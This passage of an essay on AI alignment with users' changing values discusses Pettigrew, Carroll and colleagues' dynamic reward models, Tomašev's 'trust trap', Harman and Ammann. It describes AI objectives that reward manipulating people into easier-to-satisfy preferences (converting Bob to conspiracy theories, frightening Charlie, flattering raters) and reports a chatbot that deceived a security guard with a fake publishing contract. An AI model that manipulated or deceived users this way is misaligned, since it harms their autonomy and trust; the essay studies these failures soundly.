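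Pettigrew expects a later self to be able to make these judgments, because she has much better insight into her own past than into other people's minds. But Mara has to choose before that self exists. An AI could ask parents who were once like her to make the comparisons, though they would have to remember how strongly they used to feel, and Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people may not know their own past utilities because memory is unreliable. Even a modest error could change the result. If the rise is really less than 3 of Mara's present points, the parent's rating is below 7, and childlessness comes out ahead whatever the weights are.

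### Wants that exist only if she makes the choice

Rachael Briggs, who raised the problem of comparing different selves' utilities, suggests another approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if things had gone differently. This approach gives present preferences no priority over future ones.

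One way to apply this idea to Mara is to judge each choice by the selves who would exist if she made it, and let those selves rate both lives. If she has a child, these are present Mara and the parent. Together they give life with a child 9 − 5*w* and the childless life 2 + 4*w*, so this choice passes when *w* is below about 0.78. If she stays childless, they are present Mara and her later childless self, who give the childless life 7 − *w* and life with a child 3 + *w*, so this choice passes at every weight.

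This test depends much less on matching the scales. Because the same selves rate both lives, moving the zero point on the parent's scale has no effect, and multiplying the parent's ratings by 0.7 only lowers the limit from 0.78 to 0.71. But both choices pass unless Mara's present self has most of the weight. The choice she is trying to make also determines which preferences count as actual.

Pettigrew's case of Deborah suggests that the test also counts some wants it shouldn't. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived three months from now would face no such risk, so she would much rather wait. But if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would not wish for any other. Her later preference would be actual, strong and sincere, yet hardly anyone would think it gave her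 a reason not to wait. Part of the reason to wait concerns the child rather than Deborah, but the case still shows that a parent's later gladness may do little to settle whether she chose well. Mara's rating of 9 could likewise include love for a particular child who would not exist if she chose differently.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a stricter position, which it calls "preference-affecting". On this view, satisfying the preferences people have is good, but creating new preferences just to satisfy them has no value. The 9 Mara would give as a parent is then no reason to have a child. This also explains why nobody has a reason to take a pill that would make them love counting gravel. But like a rule that uses only present values, the view gives the tactless person no reason to welcome becoming kinder unless she already wishes to be.

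Later approval counts for even less when somebody else influences the choice. Advocates of nudging, which means steering people toward an option without forbidding the others, often say that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it led to an experience that changed their values. Mara could later sincerely thank her assistant for steering her into parenthood, but she would also have thanked it for steering her away. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others are choosing who to become. Mara's gratitude could not excuse a breach of that duty, because she would have been grateful either way.

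## What does an AI do when told which self to satisfy?

A person making her own decision can leave it vague how much her later selves count, but a developer training an AI to satisfy her can't, because training needs a score and some version of her has to supply it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI would do under eight scoring rules. Every rule either gave the AI a reason to change people in ways they might object to or left it able to do very little.

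In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant is now in the position of the Russian's wife. If its developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

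### Actions that change the scoring

AI researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A *reward function* *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the step a number. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is the horizon.

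In the standard model, the reward function *R* never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions *R*_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything about her that affects how she rates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. An action can now change both the world and θ. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

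Different θs can give the same step different numbers, even if the person is in only one of them at the time. Mara today rates life with a child at 4, and the parent rates that same life at 9. To add up a total, somebody has to decide whose rating to use for each step. A problem has *normative ambiguity* when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could reach. In symbols, there is no policy π that maximizes

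E_π[Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)]

for every reachable θ. Mara's problem is ambiguous in this sense, since her present ratings favor the policy of staying childless and the parent's favor having the child.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and the way they change are fully known. Even an AI that had Mara's whole table would therefore face the problem that follows, because bad forecasts don't cause it.

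### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories, but an AI can turn him into a believer by showing him some. If it stops, he goes back to his old views. His two selves rate the AI's actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer tells the AI to maximize satisfaction as it occurs, so that whichever Bob exists at each step rates that step. The first piece of content costs 100, because the present Bob hates it. Every later piece earns 100 from a Bob who now wants it. Over *H* steps, the AI gets

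−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

by showing the content every time, and 10*H* by leaving him alone. With a horizon of two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. With three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and the advantage keeps growing after that.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which the change is irreversible. If the changed person's average reward per step can be higher than any the unchanged person could get, then an AI with a long enough horizon will always make the change. The higher average eventually outweighs any initial loss of reward, however large.

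The same arithmetic applies to Mara. Suppose her present self rates the first year and her later self rates all the others. Having a child then scores 4 + 9(*H* − 1) = 9*H* − 5, and staying childless scores 7*H* − 1. The two options tie when the horizon is two years, and with any longer horizon the AI scores higher by persuading her to have the child. Dividing both totals by *H* gives 9 − 5/*H* and 7 − 1/*H*, the same weighted averages that Pettigrew's method produced, with a weight of 1/*H* on her present self. A developer who sets the horizon at 40 years therefore gives her present self a weight of only 1/40, perhaps without noticing.

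These totals also treat every self's ratings as if they were on one scale. In another of the paper's examples, one self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the other rates them at 25 and 20, so both would rather the AI did nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10, but influencing the person once and then stopping earns 25, because the second self rates everything higher. The AI therefore influences the person to reach the second self, even though both selves would prefer that it didn't.

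Someone who believes in maximizing satisfaction as it occurs could reply that if Bob's numbers are right, converting him is right. They could add that if the present Bob dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should be more negative for a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his numbers too, and the two selves could keep raising the stakes in response to each other forever.

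A shorter horizon would protect Bob but causes trouble elsewhere. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose a misleading headline, because the headline gets a click now and loses readers' trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence isn't worthwhile for the AI with a horizon of up to five steps, becomes worthwhile at six, and stops being worthwhile at sixteen because its benefits wear off. Designers may also misjudge the horizon they have chosen. If a video site picks each clip to maximize predicted viewing time for the whole session, and keeps retraining on the results, its choices can approach those of a system that plans the whole session in advance.

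### Derek gets his wish

If an AI uses only the ratings a person gave at the start, it gains nothing by making her easier to please. This protects Bob if he starts using the AI before he believes in any conspiracies. If he starts afterward, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he loses interest it will work to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months may not help, since by then he will say that he wants to stay as he is.

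Their other example comes from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he turns against it and rates each further step at −10. An AI that uses only the ratings he gave before he became a poet will get him writing and keep him at it for as long as it runs.

The AI has done what Derek asked, and he did not ask to be happy, so it is hard to say that it misunderstood him. But by the time Derek is living this life, the self who wanted it no longer exists. The rule was also attractive because it was supposed to remove any reason to change Derek's wants, yet the AI changes them anyway by giving him a life that makes him stop wanting it.

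If the AI uses Derek's final ratings instead, it encourages him until the last step and then stops. He gives up poetry, his old ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

### Eight answers

Here are all eight objectives. The last is a unanimity rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What it rewards | How it fails |
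|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Whichever self exists at each step | Satisfaction as it occurs | Moves people into states that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The last self, for every step | Approval in hindsight | Allows any change that produces approval |
| Initial | The first self, for every step | What the person wanted at the start | Locks her in, or leaves her unhappy as it does Derek |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had if the AI did nothing | What she would have come to want anyway | Can't help her improve on those selves, and can still change her |
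| Constrained real-time | The self at each step, but the AI must leave the course of her selves unchanged | Satisfaction without influence | Rules out good influence, and often any action at all |
| Myopic | The present self, for one step only | Immediate satisfaction | Ignores later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen self, for every step | Whatever that self wants | Somebody has to choose the self |
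| Unanimity | Every self she could reach | Actions that no self rates below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period approximate the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step. A chatbot can then score well by flattering the rater. If each whole answer counts as a step, the same training resembles the myopic objective. These comparisons simplify heavily. In practice, the ratings come from many people in many moods, and Carroll and colleagues expect the result to be an arbitrary mixture that no one would have chosen.

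CEV is on the list as a privileged objective, which leaves out Yudkowsky's procedure for finding what the privileged self would want. But once that procedure gives an answer, an AI that maximizes it is serving one chosen set of ratings, so Derek's case applies. The AI could satisfy the extrapolated person by leading the actual one into a life she can't stand. Carroll and colleagues don't object to privileging the right self, but they doubt that anyone can identify it without a contestable moral judgment, and they think the ideal state may be unreachable.

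The next table shows what the AI does to Bob, Derek and Mara. The result for Mara assumes that she will stay childless if the AI does nothing, that the AI could persuade her to have a child, and that the horizon is longer than two years.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Persuades her |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Persuades her |
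| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her childless |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her childless |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her childless |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her childless |
| Privileged | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
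| Unanimity | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her childless |

Five of the eight leave Mara childless, but three of them do so only because that is what would happen without the AI. Suppose instead that pressure from her family is moving her toward parenthood, and the AI could help her resist. The natural-shifts objective would now use the ratings of the parent she would become, the constrained one would forbid the AI to prevent that parent from coming into existence, and the unanimity rule would let the parent veto any interference. All three would let the change happen, although Mara's present preferences are the same in both cases.

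So a lot depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is far from obvious for an assistant that someone talks to every day. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and say that developers should be especially careful where it is hardest to define. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison varies with the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would have done.

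### When every self has a veto

The unanimity rule has two parts. First, a policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reachable reward function. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total that *R*_θ gives to policy π, this means

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

Second, among the policies that pass, the AI may not choose one if another would be better for at least one self and no worse for the rest. The rule never compares one self's numbers with another's, so it avoids having to put present Mara and the parent on one scale. It also guarantees that no self will wish the AI had done nothing.

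Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, so the case is ambiguous. But every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the rule lets the AI encourage either career.

Most of the other examples don't have such an outcome. Present Bob rates conspiracy content below inaction, which is enough to forbid it. Each additional self a person could become adds a veto, and a single odd self can block everything. If a designer added an idealized self that the person could never become, it would also get a veto, but it couldn't authorize anything alone. An assistant under this rule could presumably still do Mara's taxes, which all her selves would welcome, but it could do nothing to move her toward or away from having a child.

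Kanwal and Tran conclude that this kind of robustness "collapses alignment into triviality" unless developers add some view about which changes are good. They overstate one step of the argument when they claim that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction always passes the rule's first part, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, because every self would rather have either career than be stuck. Their practical point still holds, because the rule will give little guidance on most questions that divide a person's selves.

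The rule can also permit too much. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so his AI assistant could get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Present Charlie would rate two units at 0 and one at −1. Anxious Charlie would rate two units at −5, but he would rate one no higher. Since neither version of Charlie would prefer one unit to two, an AI following the rule frightens him. An AI following the real-time objective leaves Charlie alone, although it converts Bob.

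The rule goes wrong here because nobody in the model rates the change from calm to anxious. Each Charlie judges how much he drinks by his own standards, and the anxiety is part of those standards. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of the model and suggest letting reward functions rate a change from one θ to another, so that Charlie could say directly that he doesn't want to be made anxious. That would help Charlie, but it might not settle Bob's case, because the converted Bob could rate his own conversion highly.

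### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and has some energy, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it.

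These numbers are the same as Bob's. The actions have the same effects too, since Diana becomes tired again if the nudges stop. Yet many people who would be appalled by an AI that converted Bob would be happy with one that got Diana off the couch. Any objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an AI might face either case, every such objective will get at least one of them wrong.

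This assumes that Bob and Diana deserve different treatment. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that they do, and allow that tired Diana may be entitled to some peace. But anyone who sees a difference has to justify it with something outside the model, perhaps whether Bob's new beliefs are true or what Diana has said she wants from her trainer.

Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model is incomplete and that a designer should add whatever makes the two cases different. But they doubt that designers can list everything relevant ahead of time for a system such as a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once. Better methods of learning what people want would not be enough either, since Bob and Diana could both be reporting their ratings perfectly.

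Kanwal and Tran add some of the missing information by tracking a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. Their AI maximizes an estimate of her well-being over the whole course of events, but it may use only policies that meet certain conditions:

- Her short-term wants and deeper values must not end up in lasting conflict.
- Her final self must be reasonably content with how things went.
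- Her preferences must not change too much or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences must not become less accurate.
- When her wants are uncertain, the AI should keep her options open.

The condition on beliefs separates Bob from Diana. If the conspiracy theories are false, the AI may not convert Bob to them, however pleased he would be afterward. A nudge to exercise need not make Diana's beliefs less accurate. The condition about the final self would do little to protect Bob by itself, because the converted Bob is content, but using it as one test among several does less harm than maximizing the final self's satisfaction.

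Mara gets less help, because she has no factual error for the AI to avoid and would be content with either life. Whether the AI could encourage parenthood would depend largely on how much change the third condition allows, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They say that deciding which changes count as improvements remains a moral judgment.

*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that the reason for a change decides which answers an AI should follow. The AI would then have to choose between the initial and later selves case by case. The paper adds that if someone's views haven't formed yet, the AI should keep asking and wait. There is little to test such a scheme on, because *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lack of real-world benchmarks for how users' preferences change over long periods. It also treats how a system could tell a passing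 interest from a lasting one as an open question.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant that keeps learning about its user may not avoid the lock-in that comes from using her first ratings forever. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, its estimate *M* lags behind her values *V* and pulls them back. As before, λ is the rate at which *M* catches up, and α is the strength of the pull.

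In the model, one set of values, *E*, best fits social conditions at any given time. *E* drifts slowly, and in some runs it suddenly jumps. Users learn from experience and move toward *E* at a rate *w*. They also drift toward their neighbors' values and change a little at random. Their utility is highest when *V* equals *E* and falls as the two move apart. When users delegate tasks, the assistant acts on *M*, so its outdated picture of them also lowers their utility. The standard simulation has 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, values with 60 dimensions, and 10,000 steps.

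For a single user and an *E* that moves at a steady speed *v*, the mathematics is simple enough to solve. The user ends up trailing *E* by

lag = *v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

Without any influence from the assistant, the lag is *v*/*w*. The influence multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. At the default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is six times what it would be without influence. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this setting more influence always means lower utility.

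The distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them settles at *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α. So someone who judges her assistant by how well it seems to know her will notice nothing wrong, however much it slows her down. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden, extreme shift in *E*, users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while users with α at 0.5 stayed badly out of step and kept using their assistants heavily.

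The effect gets worse if people's values also shape the society around them. Suppose *E* would move at speed *v* by itself, but institutions also pull it toward the average user's values at a rate κ. The speed then falls to

*v* / [1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)].

Slow users hold back the institutions they are trying to keep up with. If κ equals *w*, society moves at half its original speed when assistants have no influence, and at a third when α equals λ.

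Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user falls behind *E*, her assistant should reduce its influence on her and update its picture of her faster. In their simulation, an assistant that only reduced its influence kept its old picture of the user, and pulled her back toward her past values once its influence returned.

Tomašev and colleagues connect the result with Pettigrew's proposal, since an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives no weight to what her future selves would want. But the model scores her by her distance from *E*, which isn't one of her selves, and not by her future self's wishes. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, *E* is a privileged judge, and the proof that anchoring is harmful depends on treating movement toward *E* as improvement. Tomašev and colleagues themselves give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of a shift that people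 might do well to resist.

Suppose everyone around Bob starts to believe in conspiracy theories, and believing in them would make his life easier. *E* has then moved toward conspiracy theories, and Bob, who still doubts them, lags behind it. The adaptive assistant would respond by giving his old values less weight just when they were protecting him.

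## What separates growth in values from distortion?

Bob would be glad of his conversion to conspiracy theories once it had happened, just as Diana would be glad that her trainer got her off the couch. So later approval, the simplest test of whether a change in someone's values was growth, doesn't distinguish the two cases. People rely on it anyway. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives an example that seems perfectly sensible. Choosing between a film and an evening's work on a paper, she realizes that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work.

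Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to conceive a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait. By the same reasoning, she should go ahead, yet hardly anyone would advise it.

Harman thinks the young mother's gladness would be entirely reasonable. The mother could admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still not wish away the child she has. The error is to assume that a preference that will be reasonable later must be reasonable now. Harman states this assumption as a principle, *Reflection for Desires*: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and you won't by then be worse informed or a worse judge of value, you should have that preference already.

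A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a better-informed future self is like an expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, so it can change without any new information. The girl doesn't yet have the love for the child that would make her later preference reasonable.

Harman concludes that later gladness is good evidence in ordinary cases, where people are glad because they chose well. The evidence loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading information. The same is true if the gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman illustrates the last case with someone who likes challenging authority and is thinking of joining the army reserves in peacetime. Service would make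 her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value both traits. Harman thinks this prediction gives her no good reason to enlist.

Mara's later rating of 9 for parenthood probably comes partly from love and partly from no longer identifying with her childless self. She would be glad of having the child by seven points and glad of staying childless by four, but Harman also rejects this difference as a reason to have the child. Harman's example is a woman with four children who is barely making ends meet, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off with a fifth. The woman shouldn't have a fifth child, even though she would be intensely glad of the child if she had it and only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't, because prudence doesn't stir the passion that love does.

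Howard (2015) objects in *Transforming Others* that these exceptions rule out too much. Parents make their children learn the piano because they expect the children to be glad later, even though the lessons may shape who they become. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one future. Even the evening's work on the paper is clearly right only because Harman would have regretted going to the film. If she could have spent the evening with an old friend instead, she might have been glad either way. Howard would therefore compare the attitudes that each choice would produce. Mara would be content either way, so this comparison might help show that either choice is permissible, but it doesn't favor one of them.

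### Wants that adapt to what is available

Howard uses a story told by the writer A. J. Liebling to test whether later approval justifies an earlier act. An old French circus clown went on television and blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did.

Howard explains this with *adaptive preferences*, an idea developed by the social theorist Jon Elster. When a person's options shrink, she may, without noticing, come to prefer what she can still have over what she no longer can. Whatever the father thinks of clowning, he has to admit that broken legs will narrow his son's options, so he can't rule out that his son's gratitude will just be a way of coming to terms with the injury.

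The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and oppression. Sen argued that people deprived for a long time often learn to want little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they live. A woman whose community bars girls from school may sincerely say she doesn't want to study. An assistant that served this preference would help keep her out of school.

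Philosophers disagree about what makes an adapted preference suspect. Elster looks only at how the preference formed, which counts too many preferences as suspect. A runner who loses interest in racing after a knee injury and takes up the cello may have adapted without noticing, yet the cello may suit her very well. According to Howard, Nussbaum adds that the person must end up preferring something worse, while Anita Superson looks for preferences formed under oppression. Either condition could keep the runner's new preference from counting as suspect, but someone then has to judge which options are worse or which circumstances are oppressive.

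People with adapted preferences may also be right about what is good for them. Harman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticized the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are only showing sour grapes. Harman believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Howard and many deaf people reject. But she agrees that the preference need not be misguided, because a person can reasonably value a character that deafness has helped to form. The dialysis patients had adapted too, and they were right that their days were mostly pleasant.

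An adapted preference can be better evidence on some questions than on others. The woman whose community barred her from school may know better than anyone which of the lives open to her suits her best. Her contentment is much weaker evidence that the ban did her no harm, since she might have come to accept it whether or not it harmed her. An assistant could take her wants seriously when helping her plan her week and still tell her about an evening class.

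### The novel and the bliss machine

Adaptation is at least easy to suspect when somebody has taken options away. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two cases where nobody has removed any options.

The first is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about their own interests. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that the novel would make you an egoist too. It contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. If you read it, you will believe that it showed you a more compelling way to live. Before reading it, you might reasonably call that change brainwashing.

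The other case is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. So would you, although you currently care more about other things than about pleasure. You might call this addiction, and the machine's users could say that you are missing out. The reward signals alone don't show that anything has gone wrong, because travel, good food and romantic love produce the same kind of signals.

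In both cases, the person is certain to approve of the change afterward, and neither case involves a factual mistake that an adviser could correct. A designer therefore needs another way to tell whether the altruist has grown or been corrupted.

### Judging how the change came about

Several proposals focus on the process that changed a person's values. One, which Carlsmith discusses, is to distrust persuasion that would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could have convinced you of anything, the merits of your new belief had little to do with why you adopted it. Developers could test for this by having a chatbot argue for a value with one group and against it with another, then checking whether it shifted both groups' views equally.

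The problem with this test is that many ordinary attachments fail it. People love their home towns and their families, and would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. The novel passes, because it influences readers only through its content. Carlsmith adds that the usual objection to an all-purpose persuader is that its success has little connection with the truth. Someone who thinks there are no truths about value beyond what people would come to value can't make that objection.

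The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a more hopeful picture, which *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) summarizes. People sometimes work toward a value they don't yet fully understand, which Callard calls *aspiration*. Someone may set out to appreciate fine cooking, or to become braver, before she can see everything that is good about it. She acts on what Callard calls "proleptic" reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". These reasons give her present self a stake in the change even though she can't yet fully justify it. If Norlin's tactless person dimly senses that she is missing something in her friendships, she can begin working toward kindness before she really cares about other people's feelings.

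But people also grow in ways they never aspired to. A man might take in his orphaned nephew purely out of duty and find, years later, that he has become gentle. People can also aspire to things that ruin them. A cult recruit may work for years to feel a devotion whose worth she only glimpses. Callard's definition would exclude the recruit if what the aspirant glimpses has to be truly good, but then we would have to know what is good before we could apply the definition.

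Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways of entering a new life, which Ji (2026) describes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. A person *opts* when she confronts a transformative and often irreversible choice, aware of the life she is giving up. She *drifts* when small steps commit her to a new life before she realizes it. She *converts*, on Ji's reading, when coercion moves her to a new outlook without any real choice among alternatives.

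Ji stresses that "drifting" and "opting" describe how someone enters a life, not how it turns out. A person can drift into a satisfying life or opt for a painful one. For the same reason, the terms don't separate growth from distortion. The tactless person could drift into kindness through years of friendship, and someone else could opt for the bliss machine after thinking hard about everything she would stop caring about.

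Ammann's own proposal is about which changes in values are *legitimate*. It starts from the claim that some change is unavoidable, which means a rule against all change would fail. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they have to form new attitudes as they go. They may replace one value with another, come to value compassion as well as courage, or refine their idea of honesty to rule out misleading people, not just lying to them.

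Ammann therefore asks how far the person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Suppose two people come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something in jazz and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. The other joins a cult that instills a love of jazz with drugs and coercive persuasion. They end up with the same taste, but only the concertgoer was free to stop. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept playing it falls in between, since they neither sought the change nor were forced into it.

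Much of a young child's upbringing is growth, even though the child has little control over it. Ammann acknowledges that the account still needs to be tested on parenting and education. The freedom to stop also protects people less than it seems to, because it only helps if they still want to stop.

These tests give surprising results for the two hard cases and for Mara:

| Test | Novel | Bliss machine | Parenthood for Mara |
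|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have worked whatever its content? | No | Probably, since such strong rewards could make people prize other things | Largely, since she would have loved a different child |
| Did she aspire to the new value? | Only if she was already drawn to egoism | Only if she already sensed some worth in it | Only if parenthood already had some pull on her |
| Did she opt for the change? | Only if she knew what the book does to readers | Only if she knew what the machine does to users | Yes, if she faced how much it would change her |
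| Could she have stopped partway? | Yes, by closing the book | Yes, but each visit makes her less likely to want to | Hardly |

The tests about content and stopping both count against parenthood but not against the novel. A designer could combine them with the other two, but requiring all four would rule out having children and most other deep attachments.

### Tests and demands in AI research

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI assistant follow standards for being a good assistant, rather than its user's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the matter negotiate and agree to those standards. This would give developers grounds to forbid an assistant from secretly reshaping its user, even if she would thank it later. But the proposal leaves the negotiators to decide which changes are growth, and they would need some way to do that.

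Ji worries that AI can create an *illusion of opting*, in which people think they are opting but are really converting or drifting. In one example, a chatbot spent months praising the poems a security guard in Guangdong wrote in his spare time, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and sent him to meet an agent who never appeared. The chatbot plainly deceived him, but Ji thinks the problem extends beyond deception. A student may choose computer science because AI has made the degree look valuable, only to find that AI is also reorganizing the entry-level jobs it used to lead to. Systems that rank careers or assess prospects can also determine which futures look realistic to a person before she starts to deliberate.

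Ji responds with three demands. Under "existential honesty", a system must admit that no forecast can settle what a life will mean to someone who hasn't lived it yet. "Ecological rationality" requires advice to fit a person's circumstances, including how badly a mistake would hurt them. "Counterfactual reparation" requires institutions to keep alternatives open, record the assumptions behind a recommendation, and help people return to paths they abandoned because of bad advice. An auditor could check parts of this, such as whether the records exist. But Ji gives no way to measure whether a particular user opted or drifted, so the demands apply to designers and don't yet provide a test of anyone's change in values.

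Kanwal and Tran come closest to a usable test with their condition that an AI must not change people too much or too fast. If θₜ stands for a person's preferences at time *t*, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy, they measure the AI's influence at that time as

Δₜ = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where E is an average over the ways things might go and *d* is a measure of distance. One limit applies to Δₜ at every step, and another to its total over time. Researchers with a good model of a person could calculate this. They would first have to choose the distance, the limits and the baseline, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open.

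Averaging also creates a loophole. Suppose an AI's influence would make Mara equally likely to rate life with a child at 8 or at 0, while under the baseline her rating would stay at 4. Her average rating is 4 in both cases, so the formula measures no influence, even though the AI is certain to change her drastically.

The limit on influence may be the only condition that rules out the novel. The novel contains no falsehoods, so it need not make anyone's factual beliefs less accurate. Its readers endorse the result, and they may even have fewer conflicts between their immediate wants and their deeper values than they had as altruists. Suppose that the novel moves a reader from 8 to 2 on a 10-point scale of altruism, and that she would otherwise have stayed at 8. The distance is 6. A memoir that moved an egoist from 2 to 8 would cover the same distance, so a limit strict enough to forbid the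 novel would also forbid the memoir. The same is true of every distance measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest for preferences, because each gives the same result in both directions.

Kanwal and Tran recognize that comparing people with what they would have become without the AI helps to limit manipulation, but gives the wrong guidance when their existing course includes addiction or discrimination. The comparison would protect the preferences of the woman who never went to school from an assistant that might widen them. A designer could instead use what she would have wanted with an education as the baseline, but would first have to decide that education would have improved her wants.

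### Can a test avoid assuming which values are better?

Suppose the novel makes readers more egoistic and the memoir makes them more altruistic, but the two are otherwise alike. Both are truthful, readers of both know what to expect, and both are equally easy to put down. Any test based only on the process must give the same result for both. Many people would still call the memoir's effect growth and the novel's effect corruption. They may be right, but they are relying on the view that altruism is better than egoism.

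Ammann accepts this consequence, since legitimacy is supposed to concern only how a change came about and not whether the new values are good. Such a test can be neutral between altruism and egoism. It detects whether somebody has wronged a person by changing her, which is worth knowing, but she could go badly astray without anyone having wronged her.

Even this narrower test takes sides on some values, because it assumes that people should direct their own development and that deceiving them is wrong. A novice entering a strict religious order may want to give up control over who she becomes, and may see the freedom to turn back as an obstacle to growth. Ammann could reply that she chose to enter the order. But if she meant that choice to bind her later self, a rule that always protects the freedom to stop would override that choice. A designer could still defend the rule by arguing that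 people with very different aims have reason to want protection from coercion and lies. That argument is plausible, but it depends on a view of what matters to people, and some of them will disagree.

Some philosophers believe that there are facts about what is worth caring about, whatever anyone happens to value. If they are right, growth can mean responding better to those facts. On this view, a slaveholder who comes to care about the people he owns has noticed that they were always worth caring about, whereas the novel's readers have stopped noticing it. This explains the difference between the two books, but an AI could use the explanation only if it already knew some of the facts or could find them without first deciding which changed person to trust. If there are no such facts, the designer can check a change only against people's attitudes, and somebody must choose which attitudes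 to rely on, whether those are the person's present ideals, her later ones or the designer's own.

An assistant could follow all the rules about process without settling any of this. It would never lie to its user, pressure her or hide what it was doing, and it would warn her about the novel before she opened it. It would still have to decide whether to put the novel on the list when she asked for something good to read.

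## Which extrapolation procedures avoid fixing the answer in advance?

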